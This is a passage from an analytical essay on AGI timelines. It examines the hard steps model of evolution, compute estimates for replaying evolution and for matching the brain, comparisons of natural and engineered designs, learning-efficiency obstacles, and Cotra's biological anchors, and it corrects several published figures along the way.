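The timing does make it unlikely that several hard steps happened recently. Suppose there were seven, and the last has only just happened. The other six would be scattered at random over 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6 million ÷ 4.5 billion, or 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step separates us from our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, but a single step would be enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

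### The case for no hard steps

Mills and colleagues, who study astronomy and the history of the Earth and life, doubt that there were any hard steps. They examined the five most popular candidates from eight published lists: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. People count these as hard partly because each seems to have happened only once.

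Mills and colleagues give two other reasons why an event might look unique. The first lineage to make the step may have filled the available space and stopped others from making it. Or other lineages may have made the same step, then died out and left no recognisable fossils. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent parts only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found an amoeba that had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have heard of them.

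Mills and colleagues also explain our late arrival without relying on luck. People need air with at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere probably didn't reach that level for good until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through the Earth's history so far. Carter had assumed that nothing would have delayed our arrival for so long, but Mills and colleagues say that geologists can easily think of things that would. They claim to have found a testable alternative to his model, not to have disproved it.

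Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, still defends hard steps but accepts that the Earth took a long time to respond to each one. He adds delays during which the next step cannot happen. With delays totalling 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. He suggests the steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and the origin of people. He includes people because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

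Watson is right that oxygen does not explain the most recent part of the delay. But 400 or 500 million years is less than the time the Earth probably has left, so a delay of this length doesn't show that the last step was hard in Carter's sense. Astronomers may be able to test part of the disagreement by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other planets. If oxygen is common there, photosynthesis was not a hard step, though this wouldn't be evidence either way about brains.

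Most of this dispute doesn't matter for building AGI, because engineers already have computers and don't need to reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell. If Mills and colleagues are right, humans arrived late mostly because they had to wait for oxygen, so their lateness is no longer a reason to think intelligence is hard to build. If Watson is right, one of the three steps still bears on AGI, and nobody knows how unlikely that step was.

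### The computing needed to replay evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on whether engineers have enough computing to replay evolution. Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much they would need by counting neurons, assuming that simulating brains would take most of the computing. They assumed that 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, each with 10⁵ neurons, about as many as a fruit fly has. They then multiplied the total of 10²⁴ neurons by ten to cover all other animals.

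The next input is the computing needed to simulate one neuron. Very simple models take about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a standard realistic one takes 1.2 million. Shulman and Bostrom say that more detailed models would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons together could take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple ones. The range is therefore about 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. Finally, simulating a billion years in one year means running 10⁹ times faster than real time.

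They give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top of the range follows from their inputs, since 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴, but the same calculation for the bottom gives 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴. A result of 10³¹ would mean that each neuron needs only about one operation every 17 minutes. Unless they made an allowance they didn't mention, the low end should be a thousand times higher.

The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they estimated that computers became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ FLOP/s would take a century and reaching 10³⁴ about 120 years.

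Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in 2020. It was the highest of her several biological anchors, which are estimates, based on quantities in biology, of how much computation AGI needs. Ahuja and Schmidt list her inputs in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*: 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, 10²¹ animals alive at any time, and 10⁴ FLOP/s for an average animal, about what a tiny worm needs. Multiplying them gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

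Cotra's figure is a total amount of computing, while Shulman and Bostrom's is a rate. A machine running at 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year (about 3 × 10⁷ seconds) does about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. The table gives both figures in the same unit.

| What the estimate counts | Total (FLOP) | Rate needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| All animals as worms (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10³³ |
| 10²⁵ neurons, cheapest model | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 10³⁴ |
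| 10²⁵ neurons, simple model | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 10³⁷ |
| 10²⁵ neurons, most detailed model | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 10⁴⁴ |

After the correction, Cotra's total is within about a factor of three of Shulman and Bostrom's lowest. That agreement isn't very reassuring, because their highest total is ten orders of magnitude larger.

Ahuja and Schmidt collected the many changes that later writers have proposed to Cotra's figure. Several critics object that she left out the animals' environment, which an artificial evolution would also have to simulate. Nuño Sempere's estimates of the extra computation run from 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to 4 × 10²⁹ or more, and Ahuja and Schmidt's list still gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP after adding it. Ege Erdil got 10⁴⁵ FLOP by converting the energy the Earth receives into computing at the best efficiency physics allows.

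Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that ideal efficiency with the efficiency of a living body and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 6 × 10⁴⁰ using the efficiency of the brain. These figures look too low. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and if a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, 10¹⁶ seconds of sunlight could power nearly 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The lower figures make sense as an upper limit only if Ahuja and Schmidt left out almost all of that sunlight.

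*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* rejects counting neurons because selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings, so the activity of the heart or the weather matters as much as that of the brain. The post instead counts every atom, at one calculation per second each, and gets a total of 10⁷⁰ FLOP. But its own inputs (10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, a factor of 10⁶ for other life and the environment, and 10¹⁶ seconds) multiply to 10⁶⁰, which is the figure in Ahuja and Schmidt's list. Either number rules out replaying evolution, but engineers who want to evolve a mind don't need to simulate every atom in the body.

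Present computing falls far short of even the lowest of these totals. Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 200 trillion times larger than the compute used in the largest AI training runs of 2025, which was around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to outside estimates. El Capitan in California, the leading supercomputer of 2025, manages about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would need nearly two thousand trillion years to reach Cotra's total.

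### Why engineers might need far less

Natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Much of it goes into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. A more intelligent animal may leave fewer offspring because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, or because predators kill most animals before they can benefit from learning. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring. An engineer could select for intelligence alone, set tests that get harder in small steps, and evaluate each candidate with far less computing than simulating its whole life would take.

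Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good basis for choosing between these. Cutting Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP by 5 orders of magnitude leaves about two billion times as much computing as the largest training runs of 2025 used. Cutting it by 10 leaves about 20,000 times as much, and cutting it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a laptop doing 10¹² FLOP/s could finish in under three hours.

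Luck could instead raise the amount of compute required. If only one planet in a million with a history like ours produces intelligence, engineers who replay evolution should expect to need about a million replays. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that selection effects could raise Cotra's total by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Carter's model can't confirm or refute that upper limit, because very hard and moderately hard steps leave the same record. Engineers wouldn't have to reproduce any luck in the origin of life, but they might have to reproduce luck in the design of the first nerve cells.

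Today's AI systems can do many things that people do, after training that used a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ FLOP. They needed less computation partly because their training method adjusts a network in the direction that reduces its errors instead of trying random changes, and partly because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses symbolic language as a possible bottleneck on the way to human intelligence. If it was one, engineers who train a system on text don't have to get past it. Nobody has yet evolved a system with human-level abilities without human data, so nobody has measured how much of evolution's computation engineers could avoid.

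## How engineered solutions differ from natural ones

Evolution and engineers have often solved the same problem in very different ways. An airliner, unlike an owl, flies without feathers and carries fuel in tanks. People who doubt that AGI is near often point to such differences between brains and computers. How much a difference matters depends partly on why it exists, and many exist for reasons that have little to do with how hard the task is.

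### Why the designs diverge

A bird has to grow from an egg, using whatever food it can get, at roughly body temperature, and stay alive at every stage. It also has to repair its body while using it, and eventually reproduce. An aircraft does none of this, because a factory builds it and mechanics repair it.

In *Cats' Paws and Catapults*, first published in 1998, the biologist Steven Vogel (2000) asks why nature and people build so differently under the same gravity and in the same air and water. People often use right angles and wheels, for example, while nature rarely uses either. In a 2003 essay, *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?*, Vogel lists limits on natural selection. It has no foresight, it can change a design only a little at a time, and it tends to get stuck with designs that once worked, even poor ones. Its designs must also do several jobs at once and be made from materials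 the organism can find nearby.

The wheel shows how these limits combine. A wheel made of living tissue would need blood and nerves, which can't cross a joint that keeps turning, and a partly evolved wheel would be of no use to an animal. Some bacteria spin a tail with a tiny rotary motor, so Vogel restricts his claim to devices big enough to see. Every cell can handle metal atoms, and some marine worms stiffen their jaws with salts of zinc or copper, but no known organism makes metal itself. Smelting iron takes well over 1,000 °C, and most animal proteins break down well below 100 °C. Living tissue's inability to withstand high temperatures also rules out heat engines, which Vogel says can be more efficient than muscle and give more power for their weight.

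Engineers can also borrow designs from other machines. The Wright brothers took the petrol engine from the car and the chain drive from the bicycle. But a bat can't acquire feathers from a bird, because useful changes almost never cross from one line of animals to another.

Flapping mostly reflects the limits of animals' bodies. Jim Usherwood, who studies animal movement at the Royal Veterinary College in London, explained in *Want to fly?* (2008) that an animal's wing has to keep stopping and starting, which takes power, just as rattling a cocktail shaker does. A propeller avoids this by turning steadily. He thinks the extra power needed for flapping accounts for the shapes of many wings and the poor efficiency of most flying animals. He advises anyone who wants a machine to hover efficiently, even a very small one, to build a helicopter. This doesn't contradict the finding that small flapping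 machines may use less power than fixed-wing ones, because a fixed wing can't hover.

Engineers usually want a structure to be stiff, but many organisms save material by bending. A daffodil stem resists bending about 13 times as strongly as it resists twisting, compared with about 1.2 times for a round metal rod, so a gust twists the stem and turns the flower away from the wind, which cuts its drag by 30%. Vogel thinks nature's technology is worth studying because it is so different from ours, but that close copying has "had no glorious history".

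### What the 12% figure measures

Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, tried to quantify Vogel's qualitative contrast using TRIZ, a Soviet method for solving engineering problems. Its inventor, Genrich Altshuller, treated a problem as a conflict between two things an engineer wants. For instance, making a drill thinner helps it go in but makes it more likely to buckle. Vincent (2023), in *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs*, explains that TRIZ has 39 properties that can conflict in this way and 40 "inventive principles" for resolving the conflicts, such as dividing an object into segments or making it asymmetrical. A table based on patents shows which principles have resolved each conflict.

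Vincent's team made a matching table for living things, which drew on 500 biological phenomena and 270 functions, according to *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*. They sorted the principles into six groups, depending on whether a solution changes substance, structure, energy, information, space or time. They then compared how organisms and engineers resolve the same kinds of conflict and found a similarity of 12%, where 100% would mean that the two always use the same principles and 0% that they share none.

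The largest difference was in energy. As *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* summarizes it, engineers resolve a conflict by changing the energy used about 60% of the time, and organisms about 5% of the time. Organisms rely more on information and structure, which fits Vogel's account. Animals have to find all the energy they use, while engineers can connect a machine to a power supply.

The 12% figure is less exact than it looks. Vincent himself writes that there seems to be no record of which patents Altshuller used, and that nobody has tested statistically whether the 40 principles overlap or leave gaps. The figure also depends on someone's judgment about which principle each organism illustrates. A different set of categories could easily give 8% or 25%.

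The 12% figure also isn't the chance that a natural method will work in a machine. Wood wasps drill into trees with a tube about a millimetre thick, made of three parts that slide along one another. The wasp pulls on two parts, whose backward-pointing teeth grip the hole, and this keeps the third part from buckling as the wasp pushes it in. Engineers at Imperial College London used this method in a flexible probe that surgeons could steer through the brain. They had to make the probe soft, where the wasp's drill is stiff, and replace the wasp's senses with X-ray maps.

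### How big the gap is

Another way to compare nature and engineering is to measure how well each does the same job. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, in Astral Codex Ten, reproduces a table of such comparisons that he credits to Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Christiano's notes are informal, and he guessed or quickly looked up many of the inputs. He concluded that a machine typically needs 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as its natural counterpart for the same performance, and he thought manufacturing adds another factor of 100 to 10,000. He was surprised that the gap was so small and so consistent.

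| Machine and natural counterpart | Measure | Machine's result |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine, kidney | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart, heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel, leaf | Share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
| Solar panel, leaf | Time to repay its own cost | 10,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor, eye | Overall performance for the power used | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
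| V100 computer chip, brain | Operations per joule | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 computer chip, brain | Energy cost of manufacture | 10,000 times worse |

Checking the inputs changes some of these rows considerably. Christiano put a dialysis machine's average power at about 170 watts, and guessed that the kidneys use half a watt because they make up about half a percent of the body's weight. But kidneys use an unusually large amount of energy for their weight. Physiologists estimate that they account for roughly 8% of a resting body's energy use, or more than 6 watts, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 25.

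He estimated the energy needed to make a solar panel from its price. At a dollar per watt, each watt of panel costs as much as 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity at five cents each, and it needs about 4,000 days of good sunshine to produce that much. The fastest-growing water plants can double in half a day. But most of a panel's price pays for things other than energy. Studies that add up the energy used to make panels tend to find that the panels produce that much in a year or two, so the plants are faster by a factor closer to 1,000 than 10,000.

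The chip row assumes that a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, but estimates of the brain's rate vary by several orders of magnitude. Even with that figure fixed, the gap in efficiency between chips and the brain depends on the year. Christiano used Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip that did 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on 300 watts, about 300 times less per joule than the brain. He discounted this to between 10 and 100, partly because the V100's arithmetic is more precise than a brain needs. Nvidia's later B200 does about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 1,000 watts, at the lower precision he thought suitable. That is about 11 times less per joule than the brain, before any discount. He estimated that chips had improved about a thousandfold between 2000 and the V100. Heart pumps have not improved at that rate, so a gap that looks consistent across fields in one year will not look consistent in another.

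The sample is the weakest part of Christiano's comparison. He chose jobs where a machine and an organ both exist and he could find figures. He pointed out that many organs are missing, often because a machine a hundred times less efficient would be useless as an implant, so few people try to build one. Leaving them out makes the gap look smaller than it is. He also left out jobs at which machines are far ahead, such as lifting a hundred tonnes or sending a message across an ocean, which makes the gap look bigger. In his summary, he asks for a more representative sample and adds that it is hard to say what that would mean.

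His comparison still had some influence. For the forecast that also produced the evolution estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra looked at examples of evolved and designed systems before allowing a human-level AI ten times the computing power of a brain. AI Impacts, which researches the long-term future of AI, proposed a more systematic study in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), which lists 32 problems, from jumping to storing energy. AI Impacts has reported no results for the list as a whole, but it has published figures for flight.

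### The measure decides the winner

AI Impacts (2020) compared the energy efficiency of two animals and ten flying machines. It measured both the mass moved times distance per joule and the distance alone per kilojoule. The table gives the middle estimate for some entries.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per joule (kg·m/J) | Distance per kilojoule (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
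| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, solar-powered drone | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The Zephyr does about fifty times better than the albatross on the first measure. On the second, the butterfly does more than two hundred times better than the Zephyr and more than a hundred million times better than the 747. Much of the butterfly's lead comes from its weight of about half a gram, since a lighter flyer needs less energy to go the same distance.

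The Zephyr's victory needs a closer look. In level flight, the energy used is the drag times the distance, divided by the efficiency η with which the flyer turns energy into forward push. Lift equals weight, so

mass × distance ÷ energy = η × (lift ÷ drag) ÷ g

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For the 747, lift is about 17 times drag and η about 0.35, which gives 0.6, as in the table. But 111.7 for the Zephyr would need a wing whose lift is more than 1,000 times its drag, even with perfect motors. The best gliders reach about 70. The score is so high because AI Impacts didn't count the sunlight the Zephyr collects as it flies. It left out the energy that the albatross and the butterfly take from moving air too, so neither natural score is clean either.

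Until AI Impacts added the Zephyr in October 2022, the albatross beat every listed machine on the first measure. If we drop every entry that draws energy from the sun or wind, the 747 wins on that measure, but only machines are left. Whether engineers or evolution come out ahead therefore depends on the measure and on which energy counts. An airline would choose neither measure, because it wants to move 400 people at 900 km/h, which no animal can do.

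Whether spider silk deserves its praise also depends on the measure. Vogel quotes a newspaper review that called silk five times as strong as steel by weight and five times as impact-resistant as Kevlar. His own figures roughly support both claims. Silk and steel are equally strong for the same thickness, at 2 gigapascals, but steel is about six times as dense. Silk absorbs 160,000 joules per kilogram before it breaks, compared with 30,000 for Kevlar. But silk is only one-twentieth as stiff as steel, and it returns only about 35% of the energy that stretches it. The low energy return suits a web, which should stop a fly without flinging it out again, but the low stiffness would make a bridge hung from silk cables sag badly.

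A brain does far more per joule than a computer on many tasks, but a pocket calculator does more arithmetic per joule than any brain. Neither fact shows whether a machine can meet the specification for AGI, which is about what tasks the machine can do and, for practical purposes, how much they cost.

### When a missing feature matters

The specification can be used to tell which differences matter. When a natural system has some feature X that machines lack, the lack of X is a serious obstacle only if the answer to both of these questions is yes.

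1. Does the specification require X?
2. Will X still be hard to supply once the key variable is large enough?

Kokotajlo set out this test in his essay on birds and brains. He aimed it at arguments that a brain has some important property, that nobody knows how to give it to a computer, that evolution took ages to produce it, and that advanced AI must therefore be a long way off. He regards most such arguments as worthless. (He writes of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. That might need fewer abilities than AGI, so a feature can pass the first question for AGI and fail it for transformative AI.)

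His reason is that the brain would look much the same whether AGI was easy or hard. Suppose a very simple neural network, ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long, would match a person. Evolution still wouldn't have produced it. A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy and could hardly get through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more time to attack. Natural selection would instead favor clever wiring that did the same with less, and this would take few extra resources because selection was already acting on millions of animals. Some of the brain's complexity may also serve to make people want food, safety and children, which an engineer doesn't need to reproduce. So we should expect a small, efficient brain that is hard to understand in either case, and finding one is almost no evidence about how hard AGI is.

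By Bayes' rule, the brain's complexity is only weak evidence that AGI needs complexity, because a complex brain is nearly as likely if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of a complex brain is 100% if AGI needs complexity and 95% if it doesn't. Even odds would then shift only to 51% to 49%. Kokotajlo is right about complexity, but other facts about brains are stronger evidence. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a person's, though most of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly deals with movement. If intelligence depended only on the number of neurons, elephants should be cleverer than we are.

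Good arguments that AGI is far off can still pass the test, and Kokotajlo wrote one himself, inspired by Cotra. It concerns data efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example. AIs that learn slowly might be good enough for call centres or driving, where there is plenty of data, but not for running a company or designing new chips. By the time a slow learner had enough experience of such a job, the world would have changed, or it would have made many expensive mistakes. The argument's second part is that data efficiency is hard to achieve. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people. Larger networks do learn more from each example, but on the trend he sketches they would still fall short of people after growing by a few orders of magnitude. Searching for a better design by brute force might take roughly as much trial and error as evolution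 did. And the problem is probably not size, since nothing suggests that a learner has to be as big as a human brain to learn efficiently.

Kokotajlo called this a good argument but wasn't persuaded by it. He hadn't checked its claims, but suspected some were false. He also thought it resembled the plausible but mistaken case someone could have made against flight in 1895.

One objection is that a list of missing features could matter even when no single item does. If ten features are missing, and each independently has a 10% chance of being both necessary and hard to supply, the probability that at least one of them blocks progress is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Kokotajlo could answer that the 10% needs its own argument, since the fact that brains have a feature isn't enough to support it. The chances are probably not independent either, because one advance, such as a larger network, may supply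 several features together. Even so, the list shouldn't be dismissed without considering the main items one at a time.

### Twenty watts

The brain's low power use matters only if the specification limits power. An AGI that needed 10,000 times as much power as a brain would use 200 kilowatts. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $10 an hour, less than many people earn.

The chips would cost much more. Each chip draws about a kilowatt and rents for a few dollars an hour, so 200 of them would cost several hundred dollars an hour, about what a good lawyer charges. If the system used a hundred times the brain's power, two chips would be enough, for less than $10 an hour. Energy efficiency therefore matters mainly because it affects how many chips the job takes, and chips have been improving quickly. Efficiency would matter much more for a robot that had to carry its own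 battery.

### Learning from few examples

A child has heard roughly 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is more than 100,000 times as many, though the models could also answer far more questions about law and chemistry than a typical child can, and in more languages.

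Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, instead compares the data in bytes. At an Nvidia conference in March 2025 he estimated that a large language model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives around two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, which adds up to about the same amount. By this measure, the child doesn't learn from less data than the model. LeCun concluded that text alone will never produce human-level AI, because so much of what children learn comes from watching the world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in physical surroundings.

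LeCun's calculation shows that the size of the gap depends on what one counts, but it doesn't show that AGI needs video. People blind from birth receive nothing useful through the optic nerve, yet they can become lawyers and mathematicians. Evolution may also give children a good deal of help. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so it can't contain many facts, but it might contain a very good way of learning them.

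For AGI, the number of examples needed to train a system matters less than the number it then needs to learn a new task, because engineers can train it once and copy it. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a dictionary and a few hundred sentences of Kalamang, a New Guinean language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Other researchers later found that models got most of the benefit from the example sentences and little from the grammar explanations, so the process was closer to spotting patterns than to studying a textbook.

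The ARC-AGI-3 games test the ability to learn from few examples without supplying any, and the best score on them rose from almost nothing to well over half in the six months to September 2026. AGI does seem to require this ability, as Kokotajlo argues. But this improvement counts against the claim that the ability will stay hard to give AI systems, at least for tasks that take minutes or hours.

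### Learning by acting

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the field in which a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models are a dead end. He argued that they learn to imitate what people write, whereas an animal has goals and finds out from the world whether its actions worked. He thought that understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he had argued that methods that use growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton objects that language models, though they look like an example of that lesson, depend on human writing, which is in limited supply.

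Patel replied a week later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), that imitation and reinforcement learning work together, because learning to imitate people gives a model a starting point from which trial and error can succeed. He compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but got people to the point where they could build something better.

The evidence partly supports both Patel and Sutton. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a language model trained on text and let it practise mathematics and programming, rewarding it mainly for right answers and showing it no worked solutions. Its accuracy on a hard American school competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The model was learning by acting, on top of imitation, as Patel says. Sutton could point to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became stronger than the best chess programs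 in 2017 without any human games to imitate. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours.

AlphaZero could play so many games because a computer can run them quickly and determine who won. A surgeon can't perform 44 million practice operations, and a manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Machines can clearly learn by acting, but it is difficult where trials are slow, expensive or hard to score. In those cases, the problem is largely how to learn from few examples.

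### Learning on the job

A person who starts a new job is usually much better at it after six months, but a language model normally isn't, because its connections stay fixed after training. Patel's best version of Sutton's case, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), treats this as the main obstacle. On this view, if these models can't learn on the job, no amount of scaling will help, and engineers will need a new architecture that learns continually, as people and other animals do.

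Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a similar diagnosis to Patel in October 2025. He thought that AI agents able to work like an employee were about a decade away, partly because people can't simply tell them something and expect them to remember it. In February 2026 he wrote that programming had changed drastically since December, when coding agents had begun to work properly. Programming is only one kind of work, but it lasts for hours and involves many steps, and the change came within months of his forecast.

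This feature easily passes the first question. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form hardly any new lasting memories. He still scored above average on intelligence tests and could hold a conversation, but he forgot it within minutes. He could do a puzzle, but not a job that required him to remember what had happened the week before. If AGI means being able to do virtually any cognitive task, it has to include jobs like that.

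It is less clear whether continual learning will stay hard to supply. A neural network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it knew, a problem researchers have worked on since the 1980s. But an animal has to do all its learning in its own brain, while a machine can be retrained overnight or given what other machines have learned. Its developers can collect what thousands of copies learned and train the next version on it. It can also keep written notes and read them before each task. Better memory software was enough to take OpenAI's model to a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, without any change to the model's connections.

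Notes may not be enough for everything. A new doctor who had read an experienced doctor's excellent notes would still lack much of that doctor's skill, because much of what people learn on the job is hard to write down. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are far too short to show whether notes can replace months of experience. A better test would put an AI system and a new employee in the same job for six months, without engineers retraining the system, and compare how much each improved between the first month and the sixth.

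## Using the brain to date the arrival of AGI

The brain is evidence that general intelligence can exist, but its existence doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive. To predict a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much computing the brain does, assume how much a machine would need by comparison, and project how much computing people will be able to buy. The forecast is the year in which the projected amount reaches the amount the machine needs. Kokotajlo's graph of engines and bird muscle works in the same way, with power per kilogram in place of FLOP/s.

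### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec, who thought evolution's success should encourage engineers, made the best-known early forecast based on the brain's computing power in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because he had built robot vision systems and knew roughly how much computing the retina's job took. He scaled that figure up to the whole brain and got about 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and expected human-level AI at around the same time.

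He repeated the calculation in a 1998 paper. The retina has about a million output fibres. Each carries a signal about an edge or a movement about ten times a second, and a computer needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. He now expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

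Supercomputers improved faster than Moravec forecast. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ operations per second in 2002, and the fastest machine of 2008 ran at about a hundred times that speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, mistakenly gives 2008 as the year supercomputers reached 10¹³ in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), and credits Moravec with a nearly correct forecast. By 2010 some researchers had far more computing power than Moravec thought a brain used, but nobody had anything like AGI.

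Correcting a tenfold error in the brain estimate would not make the forecast right, because if computing doubles every year, the correction would move the date by only 3.3 years. In Yudkowsky's essay, a series of imagined conversations, the Moravec character points out that even a thousandfold error would move the date by only about ten years, to 2020.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and predicted in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would reach it in 2023. A graphics card at about that price in 2023 did around 5 × 10¹³, several hundred times less. Many people in the field now consider his date for human-level AI, 2029, reasonable, so it may turn out to be right even though his hardware forecast was wrong.

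### How much computing a brain does

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed estimates of the brain's computing power. A brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can measure its FLOP/s directly. Carlsmith instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right program to do what a brain does.

His main method was to count the brain's parts. Neurons send each other pulses, called spikes, across connections called synapses. The estimate is

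synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

A human brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which receives a spike every one to ten seconds. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike. The lowest values multiply to 10¹³ FLOP/s and the highest to 10¹⁷. The FLOP per spike is the most uncertain number, because neurons may compute in their branches as well as at the synapses, and nobody knows how much computation it takes to copy the slow changes by which synapses learn.

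He also used the method behind Moravec's estimate: find a part of the brain whose job a program can do, measure how much computation the program uses, and scale up to the whole brain. A third method gives only an upper limit. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If an equivalent computer needs no more than one FLOP for each erased bit, it needs at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Finally, he sketched a method based on how much information the brain moves around.

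Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be necessary. Both figures are for a computer that already has the right program. They leave out the work of producing that program, which is where Moravec's forecast had failed.

### Cotra's anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated the computing needed to train a human-level system, because modern AI systems need far more computing for training than for use. According to Astral Codex Ten, the kind of machine that runs GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have taken tens or hundreds of years to train it.

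*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of Davidson's later work, describes the core of Cotra's report as a model with three factors. They are the computing needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount, and how much computing developers can afford.

For the training requirement she used six biological anchors, and she weighted each by how plausible she found it.

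| Anchor | What it measures | FLOP to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computing from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | Training on tasks that last minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | Training on tasks that last hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
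| Brain-sized network, long horizon | Training on tasks that last years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by animals' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that AGI would need more than any of the anchors.

For the three brain-sized networks, Cotra starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies it by ten as an allowance for a machine. At about 10 FLOP/s for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network, roughly equivalent to a synapse), this gives a network with 10¹⁵ parameters. She then estimates the computation needed to train it, using measurements of how training computation grows with network size.

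The horizon is how long a learner has to wait to find out whether it did well. Someone playing a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone starting a company may wait ten years. If an AI can learn to write books by learning to write good sentences, a short horizon is enough, but if it can learn only from whole books, each lesson takes far more computation.

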